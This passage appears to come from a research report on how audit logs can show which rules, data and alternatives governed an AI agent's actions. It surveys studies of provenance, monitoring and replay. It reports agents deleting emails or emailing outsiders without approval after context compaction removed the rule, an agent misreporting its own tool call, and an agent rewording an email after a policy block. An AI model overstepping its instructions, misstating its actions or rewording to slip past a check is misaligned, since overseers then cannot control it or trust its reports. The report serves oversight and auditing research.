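| Agent Audit Trail | Required | Optional | Required for tool calls (data as hashes) | Optional (a number) | Required for escalations (text); optional for decisions (a hash) |
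| Rampalli's extension | Absent | Required (reference to an authorisation) | Optional (memory only) | Absent | Absent |
| OpenTelemetry, 2025 conventions | Required if available | Optional (in system instructions) | Optional | Absent | Optional (in captured messages) |
| PROV-AGENT | Optional | Optional (in prompts) | Optional | Absent | Optional (in responses) |

The column for alternatives is the emptiest, with a number as its only entry. The column for stated reasons is the next emptiest. Agent Audit Trail requires a reason only when an agent escalates, and its field for the reasoning behind a decision is optional and holds a hash. The entries for constraints are also less useful than they seem. A prompt may contain a rule, but a program can't find it there as reliably as in a field with a fixed name, and a limit that the harness enforces may not appear in the prompt at all.

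Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no shared scheme that would fill these gaps; they list unified trace schemas among the open problems. They consider PROV and OpenTelemetry useful foundations, but think neither fully covers things such as generated claims, memory items and the rationale for a tool call. Researchers also describe the same thing differently. A retrieved passage is "evidence" in work on citations, "context" in work on retrieval, and a possible source of contamination in work on security.

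The survey proposes nine relations, including `Support`, `Contradict` and `Depend-on`. Its units include policies and reasoning steps, but it has no separate category for an action the agent considered and rejected. The reviewers found the 71 works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and they acknowledge that this may have missed relevant systems. Their evidence is also weaker for monitoring tools than for citation research, because more of the work on monitoring is not peer reviewed.

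### Why a lawful log may not explain a decision

Suppose a hypothetical agent ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. Its log records when it opened each application, which model it used, the score it gave and which recruiter accepted the ranking. It also records errors and changes to the system. The provider could use this log to notice that scores had shifted after an update, and the employer could use it to monitor daily operation. Those are the purposes in Article 12, so the log might well satisfy the law.

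An applicant with a low score would still not learn much from the log. The entries would be the same whether the agent penalised a gap in her employment, misread a date, or followed the employer's instruction to prefer recent experience. Article 86 of the Act separately gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not require the log to provide that explanation.

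A more detailed log that included the employer's instruction and the text of the application could help an investigator rule out some explanations. But as with the schema rule in the billing example, the log would not show whether the instruction affected the result.

To test the instruction's effect by replaying the run without it, the investigator would need the original prompt, the same model version and the data the tools returned at the time. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a provider to log any of these.

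## How can a record show which constraints governed an action?

A record can show which constraints applied to an action if it keeps the exact version of each constraint, the text available to the agent at that step, and every refusal and approval. These entries don't prove that a constraint changed what the agent did. Many constraints are also written as ordinary sentences in an instruction file, and a program can check only some of those against a log.

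### What to save for each kind of constraint

Some constraints are text that the model reads, such as the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and files like `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Others are settings in the harness that the model may never see. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes several of these as software components. One holds lists of allowed file paths, commands and web domains, and rejects any tool call outside them. Another keeps a running total of the tokens used and refuses further calls to the model once it reaches a limit.

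| Constraint | What to save | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and instruction files | The full text, or a version identifier and a stored copy | What the rules said on the day |
| Permission scope | The paths, commands, domains and accounts open to the agent at that moment | Whether the agent avoided an action or was unable to take it |
| Policy | Its identifier, version and the clause that applied | Whether the policy has changed since |
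| Budget | The limit and the amount left | Whether the agent chose a cheap fix or could afford no other |
| Required approval | Who had to approve, who did, when, and what they saw | Whether the approval covered this version of the work |
| Responsibility chain | Each person and system that passed on authority | Who could have stopped the action |

A record needs to identify the version of the instructions that applied, because instruction files change often. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 6,541 agent commits to the instructions active at the time and found 621 distinct versions across 268 projects. Git keeps old versions of files in a project, but customers usually have no such history for a system prompt on a vendor's servers.

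A trace can record an agent's tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could stop the agent. The sample favoured sources with detailed technical descriptions, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

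### Whether a rule was in force, reached the agent and made a difference

A log that lists a rule beside an action could mean that the rule was in force, that the agent had the rule's text when it acted, or that the rule changed what the agent did. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Context compaction can remove a rule from an agent's context while the rule is still in force. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long run the harness replaces older text with a summary, usually written by a language model. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. If a log stores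 the instruction only at the start of the session, a reader could wrongly conclude that it stayed in the agent's context throughout.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern across seven models and nine tasks, with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No agent broke a rule that was fully in view, but after one compaction the agents broke the rules in 30% of runs. To isolate the cause, Chen tested one of the models, GLM-5.1, which obeyed the rule throughout a long, unsummarised text. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary without the rule, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

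Chen's other tests suggest further details to record:

- **Where the rule was.** Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory.
- **Which model wrote the summary.** GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with those of a DeepSeek model.
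- **How short the summary was.** Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15. Chen deliberately used tight limits in the main experiment, so its 30% may be higher than the rate in everyday use.

The simplest way to capture all this is for the harness to save the text it sends to the model before each important action.

Even then, compliance doesn't show that the rule had an effect. When Chen gave the agents no rule at all, they still avoided the forbidden action in 53% of runs. Models often refuse some of these actions anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Pairing a rule with a compliant action in a log would therefore credit the rule with behaviour that might have occurred without it.

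An agent may also fail to follow a rule that it has in view. Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 instructions against real commits. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough, because the median instruction had only three relevant commits and a language model wrote the programs that did the checking. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of those programs, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Still, only a very large error could erase the split between instructions that were always followed and those that never were. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed rule may go unnoticed.

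To find out whether a rule shaped a choice, someone has to run the task again without it.

### The five-part audit verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the finding an auditor wants to reach and work back to what the record must contain. They write the finding as:

`V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)`

| Part | Auditor's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| `s`, the action | What happened? | Action recoverability: enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action |
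| `c`, the context | In what circumstances? | Lifecycle coverage: the phases of the run, including retries and approvals |
| `ν`, the policy verdict | Did the action comply? | Policy checkability: the facts that each rule depends on |
| `r`, the responsible parties | Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution: the chain behind the action |
| `σ`, the integrity guarantee | Can the auditor trust the record? | Evidence integrity: protection against later changes |

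Any of the five can fail while the others hold. For instance, a log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result, so an auditor knows about the action but can't reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues don't prove that the list is complete and have not yet fully audited one system using all five.

Checking a rule against a log can produce a verdict of "comply" or "violate", or the result can be "undecidable" because the log lacks information the rule depends on. In that case, further analysis won't settle the question.

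Suppose that a rule π needs a set of fields, F<sub>π</sub>. The main proposition of Nian and colleagues is that the result is undecidable if even one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule. This follows by definition, because deciding π requires the log to supply all of F<sub>π</sub>. They concede that this "is not a deep result", but in practice it means that logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, because a million entries without a field for approval give no more information about approvals than ten do.

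They measure the problem with a decidability rate:

`decidability rate = rules that come out as "comply" or "violate" ÷ all rules`

Suppose a company has four rules for an email assistant. The log records tools, recipients, approvals and case numbers, but not the class of data the assistant read (such as public or confidential).

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tools on the approved list | Tool name, approved list | Decidable |
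| Get approval for every email to an outside address | Recipient, approval | Decidable |
| Send nothing outside after reading confidential records | Recipient, order of events, **data class** | Undecidable |
| Read confidential records only for an open support case | Case number, **data class** | Undecidable |

The decidability rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Adding the missing field would raise it to 100%. A log that proved four violations would also score 100%, so the rate doesn't measure good behaviour. It also gives every rule equal weight, whether it protects customers' data or sets the format of a subject line.

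The proposition, read literally, is stricter than an auditor needs it to be. If the assistant sent no outside email during a run, it can't have broken the third rule, whatever data it read. The missing field matters in runs where an email went out, but an auditor is most likely to examine those runs.

### Rules in ordinary language

The framework covers only "structural" rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues note that this excludes, for example, a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. A job title and a town might identify one customer but not another, and a program cannot determine which from the fields in a log.

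In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. About 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain reasoning before making changes. Software can't check these rules from file contents or system events.

The other 83% were checkable in principle, but only 26.4% of those included every command, path or pattern that a program would need. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, doesn't include the command that runs the tests. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as with a ban on updating dependencies "without approval". For rules in these last two groups, the record must also show how someone supplied the missing detail, such as which command counted as the test suite or which message gave approval.

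Whether a rule is checkable can also depend on which records the auditor looks at. Voria and colleagues examined only commits, and running a linter, a program that flags likely errors, leaves no trace in the changed files. A log of the agent's commands could show whether it followed an instruction to run one.

Some systems use a language model to translate written rules into a form that software can enforce. *VIGIL* (2026) tells the model to mark a rule "Unsupported" if it can't connect the rule to anything in the trace, which makes the gap visible. An unmarked omission is more dangerous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that enforcement can't recover a condition missing from the formal version, so someone must validate the translation before enforcement begins.

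That validation can't be fully mechanical either. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the written and formal versions should allow the same actions, but nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. The faulty checking programs in Voria and colleagues' sample most often treated an example from the instruction file, such as a particular filename, as the requirement. If a record keeps the original sentence beside its translation, a later reader has a chance to notice such errors.

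### Refusals, retries and approvals

Nian and colleagues use the case of a company's agent that queries customer records and then emails someone. A log of completed actions would have two entries:

```
query customer records    completed
send email                completed
```

In their example, however, the agent first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent changed the wording, and a person approved the second attempt. A fuller log might read:

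```
query customer records    completed
send email, version 1     blocked by policy check
revise email              completed
request approval          for version 2
approve                   granted by a named reviewer
send email, version 2     completed
```

From the short log, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. The longer log shows the retry but not whether the new wording removed the problem or disguised it. To judge that, the auditor would need both versions of the email and the clause that blocked the first. The auditor would also want to know whether the reviewer had seen the refusal, because a person who sees only the second version may approve it without knowing to check for the original problem.

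Nian and colleagues measure this kind of gap as the share of a run's phases that the log covers. If each line above is a phase, the short log covers two of six, or 33%. In a real audit, the total may be unknown, because a missing approval entry could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. An auditor would likewise learn more from an entry such as `approval: not required` than from a blank.

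### SPEAR and the "why-not" query

The prototype by Aryan and Ekaputra records refusals in this way. It runs on SPEAR, an engine that carries out a process step by step and stores each step in a graph. Before a risky tool call, the program responsible for that step checks the request against a catalogue of policies. If it refuses, it writes the refusal into the graph. For the blocked network command, the entry includes these fields:

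```
tool            shell
status          blocked
reason          policy: no network commands
policyId        POLICY-NETWORK-001
policyDecision  deny
```

The system also records who approved or denied a risky action.

For each refusal, the "why-not" query lists the reason, time, tool, policy decision and policy clause. The published query doesn't retrieve the policy identifier, though the graph contains it. The sample refusal has an identifier but no clause, so a developer would get the reason and the decision but no clause. Adding a line to the query to retrieve the identifier would be an easy fix. A harder problem is that the format has no field for the policy's version, so the identifier could lead an investigator to a policy that someone has since rewritten.

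The queries were fast:

| Query | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the run unfold as it did? | 12.69 ms | 14.04 ms |
| Why did the system block an action? | 30.56 ms | 33.85 ms |
| Which later actions used the same file? | 12.85 ms | 13.97 ms |

Aryan and Ekaputra took these timings on one small, deterministic task and have not run a user study.

### The responsibility chain

In a simple case, authority passes from a user to an agent and then to a tool, but longer chains are harder to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. B uses a third-party skill (a package of instructions and tools that an agent can load), and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call to the service, an auditor can't see that A started the task or that B chose the skill while running.

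Their measure of completeness counts an action only if the log contains its whole chain. A companion measure starts with whoever carried out the action and counts back to the first missing link. If the handover from A to B is missing, the count stops at B, even if another entry names the user. This seems reasonable, since a name with no recorded link to the action doesn't show that the person authorised it.

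Each link also needs to show what authority it passed on. A manager who lets agent A read customer records for a report may not have agreed to let B's skill send those records to another company. Shi and DiFranzo accordingly begin their description of an accountable action with who authorised it and how far that permission extended.

### The billing example with its constraints

For the billing report that began to show outdated balances, the constraint part of the record might look like this:

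```
rule              "No schema changes, including new indexes"
source            AGENTS.md, version 3f9c2e1
in force          yes (database policy, version 7)
shown to agent    yes (in the model's input at write_cache)
permissions       read and alter billing database; edit report program
budget            2,000,000 tokens; 310,000 used
refusals          none
approval          named reviewer; saw speed test only
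authority         engineer -> coding agent
effect of rule    not tested
```

The engineer can now answer two of her original questions. She knows that the agent had the rule when it wrote the cache, and she knows who approved the change and on what evidence.

She can also rule out a lack of permission or tokens as the reason the agent used a cache, because its database account could create an index and most of the token budget was left. The written rule is still a plausible reason. But the agent might have chosen a cache anyway, so the last line has to stay as it is until someone repeats the task without the rule.

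## How can a record show what data an agent read and relied on?

A record can show which data an agent could reach, what it requested and what text the model received, if the harness saves each of these separately. As with rules, finding out which of that data influenced the result requires a rerun.

### Four levels of data access

| Level | Evidence for it | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
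| Reachable | The permissions in force at the time | Every table in the billing database |
| Requested | The tool calls as the harness sent them | A query on the customer table |
| In context | The exact text that the model received | The rows that the harness passed on |
| Influential | Reruns with the item changed or removed | Unknown |

An agent can often reach much more data than its task requires. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs commands under the scientist's own user account. The operating system therefore won't stop it from reading saved login details, even if it has been told not to.

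Evidence of what an agent requested should come from the tool call itself, because the agent can misreport the request. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) mentions an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

Even an accurate log of requests can mislead an auditor about what entered the model's context. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Its harness cut any long tool result at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the space available to the model.

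When the harness shortened a result, it always removed the end of the text. In the 742 calls with shortened results, one list of containers (isolated units of running software) reached the model 4.7% of the time, while another list in the same results reached it 99.3% of the time. An auditor who saw only the requests would assume that the model had received both lists.

Many logs store only the shortened tool result, so a reader can't tell what the harness removed. Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because their transcripts kept both the full result and the text sent to the model. They also checked seven agent frameworks and found two that cut text based on its position in the output. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

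Logs usually record only the request or the context, because the harness handles both as text and can easily copy them. The model uses that text inside its own computation, which produces no event for the harness to record.

### How K-Dense BYOK records files

K-Dense BYOK is free software that runs on a scientist's own computer, with a language model of the scientist's choice. The application writes the provenance log by watching the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to it. The process works as follows:

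1. The agent makes a tool call, and the application adds one line to a plain-text log. The line includes the tool, its inputs, the time, the run and the model.
2. The application lists the files in the working folder that it can connect to the call, and whether the call read or wrote each one.
3. It computes a fingerprint of each file's contents using a standard hash function, SHA-256.
4. It labels each link between the call and a file as `observed`, `inferred` or `declared`.

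When a tool specifies the file it works on, as the reading and editing tools do, the link is `observed`. If the only evidence that a step used a file is a statement in the model's output, the link is `declared`, and the application never upgrades it.

Shell commands are harder to record, because a command can start a program that opens files the command never mentions. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after each command:

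```
before     analyse.py   counts.csv
command    python analyse.py
after      analyse.py   counts.csv   figure.png
```

The application links `figure.png` to the command as `observed` because the new file must have appeared while the command was running. If a neighbouring step could have made the change, the application labels the link `inferred` instead.

This comparison works much better for files that a program writes than for files it reads, because it detects changes in a file's size or modification time, and reading `counts.csv` normally changes neither. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that what a command did internally remains unknown. This is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know what data an analysis used, since most scientific results come from running scripts.

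### Stale citations and the recorder's limits

The fingerprints help a reader notice when a file has changed since it was cited. Suppose the agent writes a notebook entry about a figure, then fixes a bug and redraws the figure under the same filename. The entry still describes the old image. K-Dense BYOK flags any citation older than the latest version of its file, and reports each file as `current`, `stale` or `unverified`. A stale citation isn't necessarily wrong, but someone needs to check it again.

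The recorder also marks a step when it reaches one of its limits:

| Limit | What the log shows beyond it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 files in one comparison | The step was too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB for a fingerprinted file | The file's size and time, marked as not fingerprinted |
| 200 file links for one step | The number of links left out |
| 4 KB of tool inputs for one step | A shortened preview |

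These marks prevent a reader from mistaking a missing link for evidence that nothing happened. Other gaps are unmarked. If a command finishes before the application has completed its first survey of the folder, the command's changes may go unrecorded. The recorder also misses rewrites that leave a file's size and modification time unchanged, and it doesn't yet cover work sent to remote computers.

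The log's largest gap is the software environment. It leaves out the versions of Python and its libraries, and the random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). Two runs of the same script on the same data could therefore produce different results, and the log would not show why. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

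### The comparison on 20 prompts

Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial research platforms, giving all three the same 20 scientific prompts. A language model, Grok 4.5, scored the files each platform produced. "Research execution" covered whether someone else could regenerate, trace and audit the work.

| Platform | Scientific quality | Research execution |
|---|---|---|
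| K-Dense BYOK | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Science | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| Biomni Lab | 64.9% | 38.3% |

K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science used the same model, so the software around the model may account for much of the difference between them. K-Dense BYOK included a record of the software environment for all 20 prompts, and the others included none.

However, the comparison's scores don't show whether the provenance log is complete or accurate. The environment records that earned credit were files the agent had written itself, and the scoring didn't use the fingerprints in the log.

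There are other reasons for caution. The authors, who designed and ran the test, all work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK. The judge scored each set of files only once and could tell which platform had produced it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Science, says the application keeps the code and environment behind each figure. The test examined only the exported files, so it can't show whether that internal record exists.

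### Recording beneath the agent program

An operating system can record file reads that a folder comparison misses, because a program normally has to ask the system to open a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures these requests using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It also captures the agent's messages to and from the model, and it needs no changes to the agent. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

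The two streams are difficult to link. The operating system might record that process 4127 opened `counts.csv`, but not which instruction led to it. To link them, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent's own process, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a filename or command in the response also appears in the event.

Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they say these clues "definitively establish causal relationships". Two agents can open the same file at nearly the same time, and a scheduled job can run hours after the agent that created it has stopped.

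*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a more cautious program, which links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one plausible candidate, and labels the link as inferred and non-causal. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record and left one similar process, the program could still link the command to the wrong one.

Such omissions are likely when a recorder checks only at intervals. ExecWeave's portable version, which runs on several operating systems, detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. This version also increased running times by 62% to 409% in tests that involved many files and processes.

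Another approach is to label the data itself. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label. When the agent writes a file, a kernel-level recorder attaches the label to that file and passes it to any process that later opens the file. This let the researchers connect a file written in one session to an action in a later one, with a slowdown of at most 8%. They haven't measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. If labels spread too easily, nearly everything on a busy machine could appear to depend on the agent.

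Operating-system records also have limits that better matching won't fix. Wong and Chen note that a record of a file being opened doesn't show which bytes the program read, and that local monitoring doesn't capture what happens inside a remote service. If the billing database runs on another server, a trace from the agent's machine may show a connection but not the rows returned. The company would need to save the query and its result, or obtain a log from the database.

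### Fresh data and old memories

A fingerprint can show which version of a file the agent read, but not whether the file was up to date. For a database table that changes all day, a record also needs the time of the query and, if the database supports it, an identifier for the state of the data at that moment. Without these, an investigator might rerun the query a month later and examine rows the agent never saw.

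Some agents also have a memory system, which stores notes from earlier sessions and adds relevant ones to the context later. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes one such system, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each pair of messages. A second model call compares each fact with similar stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry. The agent may therefore read a paraphrase that a model has revised several times. If the system overwrites the old text, nobody can recover what an earlier run read.

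Old notes can also remain in use after they stop being true. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may still be highly relevant to a query, so a search based on relevance will keep retrieving it. PACMI uses a graph to record which memories depend on which others, so that new evidence against one can also cast doubt on those derived from it. It keeps the old entries as history, which an auditor would need to explain past actions. But its tests started with the graph already in place, and building one from ordinary notes may be harder.

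*MoM* (2026) keeps a provenance ledger and a current status for each memory, and reports fewer stale answers on three benchmarks. An audit log could store the same details each time an agent reads a memory: the exact text, its source, when the system wrote it and whether anything has replaced it.

### Testing what influenced the result

The rerun that tests a rule's effect works for any other item in the context too, and is called a leave-one-out test. A simple version of the measure is:

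`influence of an item = P(action with the item) − P(action without it)`

For example, if an agent writes a cache in 8 of 10 runs with a note in its context and in 3 of 10 without it, the note's estimated influence is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With so few runs, the estimate is rough.

A test that removes one piece of data at a time can miss data that matters if the same information appears elsewhere. In a travel-portal example from database research, BayTours had two boat tours, and either was enough to include BayTours in the result. Removing either tour alone would not change the result, so neither would seem to have any influence.

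Sehgal and colleagues saw the same effect in an agent. They rearranged the tool results so that the cut removed the faulty process from every listing, and predicted that the agent would make more mistakes. The agent still named the right process in all 15 runs, because the name also appeared near the top of other tables. But the missing data raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 76, an effect that a test of the final answer alone would not detect.

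Changing an item can sometimes be more informative than removing it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The tester replaces a value in the documents with a false one and asks the question again. If the answer contains the false value, the model used the documents, and if it contains the original, the model relied on its training. The tester discards answers that contain both values or neither, and can't use the test if the question already contains the value.

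A citation can support an answer that the model didn't get from the cited source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia. Training the models to give correct answers didn't reduce the rate. Wang and colleagues note the reverse case, in which a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

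For longer agent runs, the evidence is still limited. *TRACER* (2026) used a model to predict how keeping one tool's full output instead of a shortened version would affect the cost of the rest of the run. It then restarted the agent from a saved point and measured the effect, using three paired runs for each version. The predictions got the direction of the effect right in 84% of cases, and their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). The predictions are useful for deciding what to test first, but an auditor investigating a particular action would still want the rerun.

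Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, assembled more than 1,300 agent runs to compare methods of identifying what caused an agent's action, including leave-one-out tests. Each run has one item marked as the main cause of an action. A language model helped to choose these items and people reviewed them, so a method could score well by picking the item that looks like the most plausible cause in the log, whether or not it caused the action. The methods' performance varied substantially between types of run.

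Some methods ask a language model to identify the source of an action from the log, without a rerun. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) does this, but doesn't claim to identify what happened inside the model that acted. The language model's answer could help an investigator choose what to remove first in a rerun. A record should label that answer as inferred, as K-Dense BYOK does with uncertain file links.

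Reruns also take preparation and money. The vendor may have withdrawn the model version the agent used. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model doesn't always give the same output for the same input, so each test needs several runs. Testing 40 items ten times each would take 400 runs, plus the unchanged runs for comparison. These runs might also show other actions the agent could have taken.

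### The billing example with its data

The data part of the record for the billing change might look like this:

```
could read         all tables in the billing database
requested          id, name, balance from customers (query saved)
returned           48,210 rows; fingerprint 9b41d7...
entered context    first 50 rows (exact text saved)
data as of         3 June, 10:42
memory read        "Balances change only at month end"
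memory source      coding session, 14 January; not checked since
file written       report program; fingerprint e07c52...
influence          not tested
```

The engineer can now see what the agent read before it wrote the cache. The model received only 50 of the 48,210 rows, and none of the three columns showed when a customer had last paid. It also received a note from January about when balances change. The note was correct at the time, but in March the company began accepting payments on any day.

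The rule against indexes may explain why the agent chose a cache, and the old note may explain why it kept the stored balances for so long. The engineer could test the second explanation by restoring the saved context, correcting the note and running the step several times. If the agent usually chose a much shorter storage time, that would be good evidence that the note had contributed to the error. Meanwhile, she should correct the note in the memory store, since the next agent to work on billing may read it too.

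## Can a record show which alternatives an agent considered?

A record can show the alternatives that an agent wrote down or tried. Rerunning the model from a saved state can show what else it was likely to do at that point. Neither gives a complete list of what the model considered during a particular run.

### Design rationale before agents

Engineers and planners recorded rejected options long before coding agents existed, a practice known as design rationale. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed Issue-Based Information Systems (IBIS), in which a team records each issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), a notation from around 1990, links each option to the criteria that count for or against it. An architecture decision record, a format that Michael Nygard popularised in 2011, is a short text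 file about one decision, usually stored with the code.

In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements argued in the 1980s that people never design software in the orderly way that documents suggest. Designers learn important facts halfway through, backtrack, and reuse favourite ideas from other projects. Parnas and Clements advised designers to fake a rational process by writing the documents it would have produced, and to revise them after each change as if the change had been planned from the start. Parnas and Clements also recorded every alternative they had rejected, with the reasons, so that a maintainer could look them up years later.

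A tidy list of rejected alternatives, written afterwards, suits maintainers, who want "to understand the programs, not to relive their discovery". But someone investigating an agent's mistake often needs to retrace how the agent reached its decision. The list might give excellent reasons for rejecting an index that nobody had thought of at the time.

People often stop keeping such records. Parnas and Clements argued that programmers expect documentation to be useless, so they write it as an afterthought, which makes it useless. By the end of a project, programmers also take the major decisions for granted and document small details instead. Designers do the work of documenting, while much of the benefit goes to whoever maintains the program later. Parnas and Clements were discussing documentation in general, and they drew on experience rather than a study. Their main success story is a requirements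 document for aircraft software. Testers still used it years later, but that doesn't show that anyone consulted the rejected alternatives.

Agents can now write records of the alternatives themselves. *Tracybot* (2026) describes an editor extension that turns a coding session into an architecture decision record. The record includes the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose, if the planning prompt contains them. In *Lore* (2026), agents add `Rejected:` lines to commit messages so that later agents don't repeat dead ends. These lines can remain after the reasons for them no longer apply. For example, `Rejected: new index` might keep agents from adding an index after the company had lifted its ban on new ones, although Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated.

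### The Agent Execution Record

In March 2026, Vispute and Kadam proposed a more detailed format, the Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent records its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (how that changes its strategy).

In their example, an agent investigates failed connections to a database that runs on three machines, or nodes. Its first plan is to check the name lookup, the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each node), the network and any recent changes. It begins as follows:

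| Step | Intent | Result | Observation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule out a network cause by checking the name lookup | The name resolves to three addresses | The name lookup is healthy | Move on to the listeners |
| 2 | Find the failing node | Nodes 1 and 2 are fine; node 3 has no listener | This explains the failed connections | Find out why node 3 failed |

The agent then writes a second plan, which concentrates on node 3 and identifies step 2 as the reason for the change. Two more steps lead it to conclude that the node ran out of memory. Its final verdict includes a list called `alternatives_rejected`, which points to the step that ruled out each one:

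```
hypothesis                   rejected_by   reason
SCAN DNS misconfiguration    step_001      All 3 VIPs resolving
Network partition            step_001      All nodes reachable
```

The first line refers to the name lookup, and a network partition is a break that stops the nodes from reaching each other. The pointers let a reader check each rejection, and step 1 doesn't support the second one. That step only looked up a name, which can succeed even when a machine is unreachable. Step 2 would have been better evidence because it returned a status for all three nodes. The agent dropped the network check when it changed plans. It also dropped its review of recent changes, and the list doesn't mention recent changes as a possibility.

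Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct an agent's intentions from its tool calls. Suppose two agents both check the listeners at step 2. One is working through each layer of the system in order, and the other has noticed `TNS`, a prefix of Oracle's network error codes, in the error message. Their tool calls and results are identical, but the agents might act differently on a ticket without that prefix. The model's response may include a reason, but the reason may also be missing, invented afterwards or worded differently in each run.

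This is a good argument for recording intentions at the time, but it doesn't show that the stated intentions are true, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge. They also hadn't yet carried out their planned evaluation, which was to include experts' ratings of the stated intent of 50 sampled steps.

### Declared, visible and estimated alternatives

The evidence for an alternative can come from the agent's own account, from the trace or from reruns:

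| Evidence | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | A list or explanation written by the agent | Options the agent left out |
| Visible in the trace | Abandoned plans, refused requests, failed or undone attempts | Options the agent dropped before acting on them |
| Estimated | Many reruns from the saved state | Rare options, and whether the model weighed an option in the original run |

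A declared list can also include options that the agent thought of only when it wrote the list.

Visible alternatives are stronger evidence that the agent pursued an option, but ordinary tools often discard them. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers who used AI assistants. One tried to save a commit after every AI change but found it annoying and often forgot. Another said returning to an earlier point in a chat erased what came after it.

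Exarhakos and colleagues built an editor extension, EvoGraph, that automatically saves each prompt and code change as a point on a branching graph. A developer can return to an earlier point and try something else without losing the abandoned branch. Participants in a 20-person test felt that EvoGraph helped them explore alternatives and took less mental effort than an ordinary chat interface. The test didn't measure whether an outside investigator could use the graph to explain a decision.

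### Resampling from a saved state

A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes this as:

`a_k ~ π(· | s_k)`

Here `s_k` is everything the model receives at step k, `π` is the model's probability distribution over possible actions, and `a_k` is the action drawn from it. A log of the original run contains only one draw. An investigator can estimate the distribution by resampling. This involves restoring the state saved just before the decision, running the model from there many times, and grouping the runs by what the agent does. A leave-one-out test compares sets of these runs with and without a particular item, such as a rule.

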